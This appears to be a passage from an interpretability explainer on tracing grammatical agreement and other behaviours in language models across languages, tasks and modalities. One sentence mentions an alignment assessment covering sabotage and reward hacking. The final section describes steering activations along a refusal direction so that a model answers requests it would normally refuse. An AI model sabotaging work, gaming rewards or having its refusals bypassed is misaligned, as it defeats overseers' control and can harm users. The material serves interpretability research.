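The model uses the same algorithm and many of the same main components for English and Spanish, but the two differ somewhat near the output. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect in both languages. Head 4 in layer 17, the last layer, also favored the correct verb, while head 7 in that layer worked against it. The neuron that promotes both singular and plural verbs played the same role in both languages. The last MLP contributed more in Spanish, partly through neurons specific to languages other than English.

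Ferrando and Costa-jussà then tested whether the head represents number the same way in both languages. They took its number direction from 50 English sentences and scaled it to the length of the head's output. Adding this vector to the head's output in Spanish sentences with a singular subject made the model prefer the plural verb. Subtracting it in sentences with a plural subject made the model prefer the singular. The most probable words other than verbs mostly stayed the same.

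This is good evidence for a shared number direction, but the added vector was as long as the head's entire output, and number normally accounts for only part of that output. Swapping only the component along the English direction between a singular and a plural Spanish sentence would be closer to the model's normal operation.

The Spanish pairs also differ in more than the subject noun, which is the only word that changes in the English pair. In the plural version, "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante", the article and the verb inside the relative clause are plural too, so the head could get number from "Los" or "ayudaron" as well as from "ingenieros".

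### Shared layers and separate neurons

An earlier study found much less sharing. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, swapped neurons one at a time across minimal pairs in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They tested multilingual BERT, monolingual BERT-style models, and XGLM, a multilingual left-to-right model with 564 million parameters.

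In the multilingual models, the neurons with the largest effects were in similar layers for each language, but the individual neurons mostly differed. In XGLM, the top 30 neurons for English and French overlapped more than expected by chance, but much less than the top neurons for different English sentence types did. In multilingual BERT, most overlaps between languages were no greater than chance.

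This could mean that these models use the same algorithm with different components. But the choice of units may also hide some sharing between languages. The neuron counts in Mueller and colleagues match the number of entries in the layers' output vectors, not the number of neurons inside the MLPs. A number direction spread over many entries could be the same in two languages, yet different entries could rank highest in each because the direction promotes different verbs. Ferrando and Costa-jussà could detect such a direction because they examined the whole output of a head.

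### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Features are a better way to look for shared directions. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3 8B and Aya-23 8B. Llama's training text was mostly English, while Aya was designed for 23 languages. The researchers also trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each language, then found the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

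For some concepts, the features overlapped by up to 50% across languages. Two languages with 50% overlap would share about 21 of the 32 features. Overlap tended to be greater for concepts that occur in more languages, such as number. When the researchers removed all the features shared by at least two languages in Llama, average probe accuracy fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it almost as much, to 64%.

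Each of these probes takes as input the sum of the activations over all the words in a sentence, so a plural noun anywhere could help it predict "plural". This differs from measuring agreement, because choosing the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet" requires identifying which noun is plural. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the text the model generated.

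They therefore tested features in translation between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing a single feature often changed the number, tense or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. However, they had to tune the feature's strength for each concept and language, often to values far above normal, and some outputs were nonsense. This shows that shared features can influence grammar in several languages, but not that the features form a shared agreement circuit.

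Even a model trained mostly on English can have features that promote verbs in several languages. In Pythia-70M, the main feature for plural verbs promotes "are" and "have", as well as Portuguese "são", French "sont" and Italian "hanno". Solinsky and Pakhomov found this by comparing the feature with the unembedding vectors, which doesn't show that Pythia uses the feature to make verbs agree in Portuguese, French or Italian sentences.

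### Attribution graphs for multilingual models

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) made attribution graphs for models they trained on different mixes of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Some models were trained mostly on English, some on equal amounts of all five languages, and one on no English.

They scored how multilingual each feature was by its normalized entropy:

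score = −(sum over languages of p log p) / log 5

where p is the language's share of the text sequences on which the feature is active. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one split equally between two languages scores 0.43, and one split equally among all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the output. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, so the shared features can't simply be English ones. A 4-layer model didn't show the pattern. Near the output, a small set of very active features helped determine the output language, and the researchers could switch it to another language by changing those features.

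If agreement works the same way, a graph for a French sentence might have language-specific features for the noun, shared plural features in the middle, and features for French verb forms near the end. Gemma 2B partly fits this pattern, with its shared head in layer 13 and its non-English neurons in the last layer. But Harrasse and colleagues used prompts about things like seasons, opposites and "a cup of", not agreement, and their circuits for determiners (words like "the") stayed mostly language-specific. A high score also doesn't show that a feature does the same job in each language, only that it is active in several.

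### Languages with richer agreement

English is unusually easy to trace because so little agrees with the subject. Spanish marks number on articles and most verbs, and other languages also mark case or gender. Mueller and colleagues thought the case endings in German and Finnish, which help show which noun is the subject, might lead to different results. But multilingual BERT used similar layers for all five languages tested, including Finnish, which is unrelated to the others. This suggests that the model organizes agreement similarly across these languages, but it doesn't show whether the model used the case endings to find the subject.

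Gender could make number features less distinct. Brinkmann and colleagues found that masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6% of their multilingual features, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of grammatical properties. Many languages express gender and number with a single ending. In such a language, swapping a "singular" feature might also change gender, and a test that compares only two verb forms would not show the change in gender.

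Tokenization makes these languages harder to study. Studies usually require each noun and verb to be a single token, and fewer words qualify in languages with many endings. Mueller and colleagues left out XLM-R, another multilingual model, because it split too many of their words. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models often split Arabic words into small pieces, which the first layers had to reassemble. A number signal might then appear later in the network than it does for "keys". Encouragingly, in English, Pythia-70M seems to use the same features for the last piece of a split singular verb as for a singular verb that is one token.

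Spanish would be a good next test because the basic circuit in Gemma 2B is already known. A researcher could swap number at the article, the noun and the relative-clause verb one at a time. If the noun has most of the effect, the Spanish circuit is much like the English one. If the article or the relative-clause verb matters as much, the same head may be combining several signs of number instead of copying number from the subject noun.

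## Whether the method carries over to other concepts

Subject-verb agreement is close to an ideal case for tracing. Number has only two values in English, and a single noun determines which one the verb needs. The right answer is rarely in doubt, changing one word gives a minimal pair, and the model's choice shows up in one token. Other behaviors lack some of these properties:

| Behavior | Possible values | What determines the answer | Competing outputs |
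|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 2 | One noun | "is" / "are" |
| Reflexive pronouns | 2, plus gender | One noun | "himself" / "themselves" |
| Clauses with a missing object | 2 | One word, such as "who" | "." / "him" |
| Recalling an athlete's sport | Many | A name and the word "sport" | "basketball" / any other sport |
| Two-digit addition | Many | Two numbers | "95" / any other sum |
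| Refusing a request | Unclear | Possibly the whole prompt | Many possible wordings |

### Other kinds of agreement

Reflexive pronouns are the closest case. In "The consultants injured themselves", the pronoun agrees with "consultants". Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 that handle number for verbs and for reflexives. They trained a mask on one attention layer or MLP to keep few neurons while making the remaining output separate singular from plural. They then tested whether the full model got worse at choosing the right form without the neurons the mask had kept.

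In GPT-2 Small, the attention part of layer 6 mattered most for both subject-verb agreement and reflexives. Removing the neurons the method found hurt performance, while removing the same number of random neurons from the rest of the layer did not. But the neurons for the two tasks hardly overlapped. In GPT-2 Medium, the method found a circuit for reflexives but none for subject-verb agreement.

This doesn't prove that GPT-2 Small has two separate mechanisms. The reflexive prompts end in a verb, as in "the consultants that the parents loved doubted", so the two tasks need number at different points in a sentence. Also, the mask finds one set of neurons that separates singular from plural, but there may be others.

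Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, made a much larger comparison. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of residual-stream entries, or units, that best distinguished the two kinds of sentence at the last token. They then measured how many units two phenomena shared:

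| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same phenomenon, different sentences | 63% to 95% |
| Within determiner-noun agreement ("these keys") | 69% |
| Within subject-verb agreement | 40% |
| Within pronoun agreement | 23% |
| Between different kinds of agreement | 15% to 23% |
| Between agreement and other grammar | 6% to 8% |
| Between agreement and a change of word that keeps the grammar intact | 13% |
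| Control with shuffled labels | 1% |

Different kinds of agreement therefore share far more units than chance would predict, and more than they share with other grammar. However, the 13% control weakens this result. For that control, the researchers changed only the meaning, by replacing a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency. So some of the overlap between kinds of agreement may come from units that respond to any unexpected word.

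The sentences also include the agreement error, so a unit may respond to the mismatch in "The keys to the cabinet is" without having helped to carry number from "keys". Tracing avoids this problem because it compares "key" with "keys" before the verb appears.

Removing the units for a phenomenon reduced accuracy on it by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for removing random units, though the average drop ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points across models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether removing only the shared units harms several kinds of agreement, and they describe their evidence as mainly correlational. A stronger test would find a number direction using verbs, swap its value from plural to singular in a sentence with a reflexive, and check whether the model's prediction changes from "themselves" to "himself".

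### Agreement with a word that comes later

After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the right verb is "is", because one dog remains. The model can't copy this singular from a noun, so it has to subtract first. Changing "4" to "3" makes the right verb "are", so a minimal pair still exists, but the changed word doesn't itself have the grammatical number of the correct verb.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used attribution graphs to study such prompts in Qwen-3 models, and also prompts where the model had to choose between "a" and "an". For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an accountant". Only the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" reliably, while the two smallest always preferred "a".

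The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which promoted features for the right article. Removing the planned-word features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Multiplying random features didn't help. Changing the planned-word features had almost no effect when the right article was "a". The planned word apparently matters mainly when the model has to override its usual choice, much as a plural subject has to override Pythia-70M's preference for singular verbs.

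The researchers also report success with "is" and "are", but less success with grammatical gender. After "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is"), the model should continue with "el", because "pulpo" (octopus) is masculine. The planned-word features responded to the English word "octopus", which has no grammatical gender. A graph can therefore include the right concept without showing where the model gets the gender.

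### Clauses with a missing object

"I know who the man liked" is complete because "who" is the object of "liked", but "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Linguists call the link between "who" and the empty object position after "liked" a filler-gap dependency. The agreement procedure suits this dependency well, since changing "who" to "that" changes what should come next from a full stop to "him".

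Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied seven filler-gap constructions in Pythia models, including questions and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked". They trained directions on some of the constructions with distributed alignment search, the method used to find the number direction in Pythia-1B, and these directions also worked on constructions left out of training. The directions had much less effect on subject-verb agreement, so the same method works for both kinds of grammar but finds mostly different mechanisms.

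*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) used activation patching to find the heads involved. In Pythia-1B, the main ones were heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9, all well before the main agreement head in layer 13. Yet strengthening these three heads also improved the model's agreement performance, but only when a phrase or clause separated the subject and verb.

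Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the three heads may help with sentence structure in general. The heads could help the model identify the subject without carrying its number, and strengthening them doesn't show whether they carry it.

In their study, directions trained with distributed alignment search worked poorly on sentences with new vocabulary and structure, while ordinary patching gave consistent results. Trained directions should therefore be tested on words that were not in their training data.

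### When one output has no natural rival

English allows "any" only after certain words, so "No student has liked any" is grammatical but "The student has liked any" is not. Kumon and Yanaka found no single mechanism for this across eight kinds of sentence. The most important heads and MLPs varied with the word that permitted "any", such as "no", "if" or "only".

The choice of output is also harder here. "Some" is often acceptable whether or not the sentence permits "any", so comparing the two words would not isolate the rule. They instead compared the probability of the same word after two prompts:

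gap = log p("any" after a prompt that permits it) − log p("any" after one that doesn't)

A component's effect is then how much swapping its activations between the two prompts reduces this gap. This keeps the minimal pair and the intervention but doesn't require a second answer.

### A fact with two sources

A model may need more than one part of the prompt to recall a fact. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph had two main paths. One started at "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general, including basketball and football. The other started at the name, promoted basketball and suppressed football.

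Interventions supported this account. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features strongly affected the answer but affected the other group less. Suppressing the basketball features between the name and the answer also had a large effect.

Contrasting two answers is useful for agreement, but it would hide half of this mechanism. Suppose the "sport" path adds 3 to the logits of both "basketball" and "football", while the name adds 2 to "basketball" and subtracts 1 from "football". In a graph for the difference between the two logits, the name contributes 3 and the "sport" path contributes nothing. That graph would explain why the model chose basketball over football, but not why it named a sport at all. Explaining that would require a second contrast, between sports and other words.

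### Adding two numbers

Addition combines its sources differently, because neither number alone determines any digit of the answer. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the size of the sum at different levels of precision.

Suppressing the last-digit features of either input number weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for the sum's rough size mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of the inputs did the reverse. These results are better evidence for parallel paths than a wrong answer alone, because they show which later features changed and which did not.

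The graph also had features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a step like this is necessary. Suppose a feature receives a separate contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. Then its inputs for four sums must satisfy

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for both ways of making 5 on the left, the total is positive, so it must also be active for at least one sum on the right. Those sums are 4 and 6. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't read the two numbers directly and needs an intermediate step. Agreement in the running example doesn't, because "keys" alone determines the verb.

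Minimal pairs can still separate the paths. Changing 36+59 to 36+58 changes the last digit of the sum but barely changes its size, while changing 36+59 to 26+59 changes the size and keeps the last digit.

### When attention makes the choice

The method was less suited to a multiple-choice question, for which the graph from Ameisen and colleagues did not show how the model chose its answer. Suppose a question about the capital of France has the options "(A) Rome" and "(B) Paris", and the model answers "B". A graph can show that the letter came from the second option. But if the model selects an option by directing its attention heads to it, the graph leaves out how the model recognized Paris as the correct answer.

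The same limitation can make a word look less important than it is. In the graph for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", "National" had very little influence, but the researchers suspect it mattered mainly by changing where heads attended.

An agreement graph has this problem too, but it still shows the model turning a plural noun into a preference for "are". In the multiple-choice case, the graph shows little more than the model copying a letter. A useful minimal pair would swap "Rome" and "Paris" while keeping the letters in place, and the analysis would have to cover the attention heads' queries and keys.

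### Similar shapes in different graphs

Graphs for very different prompts often contain the same small pattern, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third. Biologists call this a feedforward loop. In the invented agreement graph, the plural-noun feature P affects the output directly and through the plural-verb feature V. In the basketball graph, the "Michael Jordan" features likewise affect the answer directly and through basketball features.

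Much of this similarity follows from how attribution graphs work. Information only moves forward, so cycles are impossible. The residual stream keeps what a feature writes, so many later nodes can read it. If two later features respond to similar vectors, anything that promotes one will tend to promote the other, which creates more feedforward loops. Comparing a graph with random forward-only graphs of the same size would correct for the absence of cycles but not for later features responding to similar vectors.

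Attribution graphs with similar shapes are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that successful planning graphs often had a similar pattern, in which features for a planned word activate features that prepare for it, but concluded that the models don't use one circuit for all planning tasks.

Blocking one side of a loop is more informative than counting loops. When the researchers changed the planned-word features but held all other features fixed, the effect on "a" and "an" was much weaker. Much of the effect therefore passed indirectly through those other features, and the shape of the graph could not have established this.

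### Larger models and images

The same study, published in April 2026, covers models of up to 14 billion parameters and is, by its own account, the largest feature-circuit study on open models. Researchers have also applied attribution graphs to much more capable commercial models. Anthropic lists them in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 among the interpretability methods it experimented with during its alignment assessment. The assessment covered topics such as sabotage and reward hacking, which are much harder to reduce to a choice between two words.

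Images create a different problem, because their tokens have no text to help people label features. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Gemma 3 4B, which turns each image into 256 tokens, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. To interpret features on these tokens, they mapped which parts of the image the vision encoder attended to, but people still had to group the features by hand. Their interventions are weaker evidence than those on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they ran them on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs rather than on the original model.

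*DifFRACT* applied attribution graphs to image generators and used them to choose which features to edit to correct a model's default colors. Editing these features corrected the color more often, and destroyed the object less often, than editing features chosen because they were active together. In one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the edits still destroyed a third of the objects.

### Replacing the contrast between two words

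Minimal pairs also work for concepts with more than two values. Rhyme has many values, but a researcher can pair any two couplets that rhyme differently. In Qwen-3, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suppressed the rhyme features at the end of one couplet's first line and added those from another couplet. The larger models then completed the couplet with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, they rhymed about 60% of the time.

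A refusal is harder because it has no single answer token. A model can begin with "I can't", "Sorry" or many other phrases, and a graph for one of them may mostly explain the wording. The study suggests tracing back from a direction in the model's activations instead. One way to find it is

direction = average activation when the model refuses − average activation when it complies

The quantity to explain is then the dot product of this direction with the activation on a new prompt, instead of the difference between two logits. The rest of the graph calculation stays the same.

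The direction needs its own test first, because it captures everything that differs between the two groups of prompts. If all the refused prompts mention weapons and the others don't, the direction may represent weapons instead of refusal. Using prompts on the same topics in both groups would reduce this problem. The researcher could then change the activation along the direction in the original model and check whether the model refuses harmless requests or answers ones it would normally refuse.
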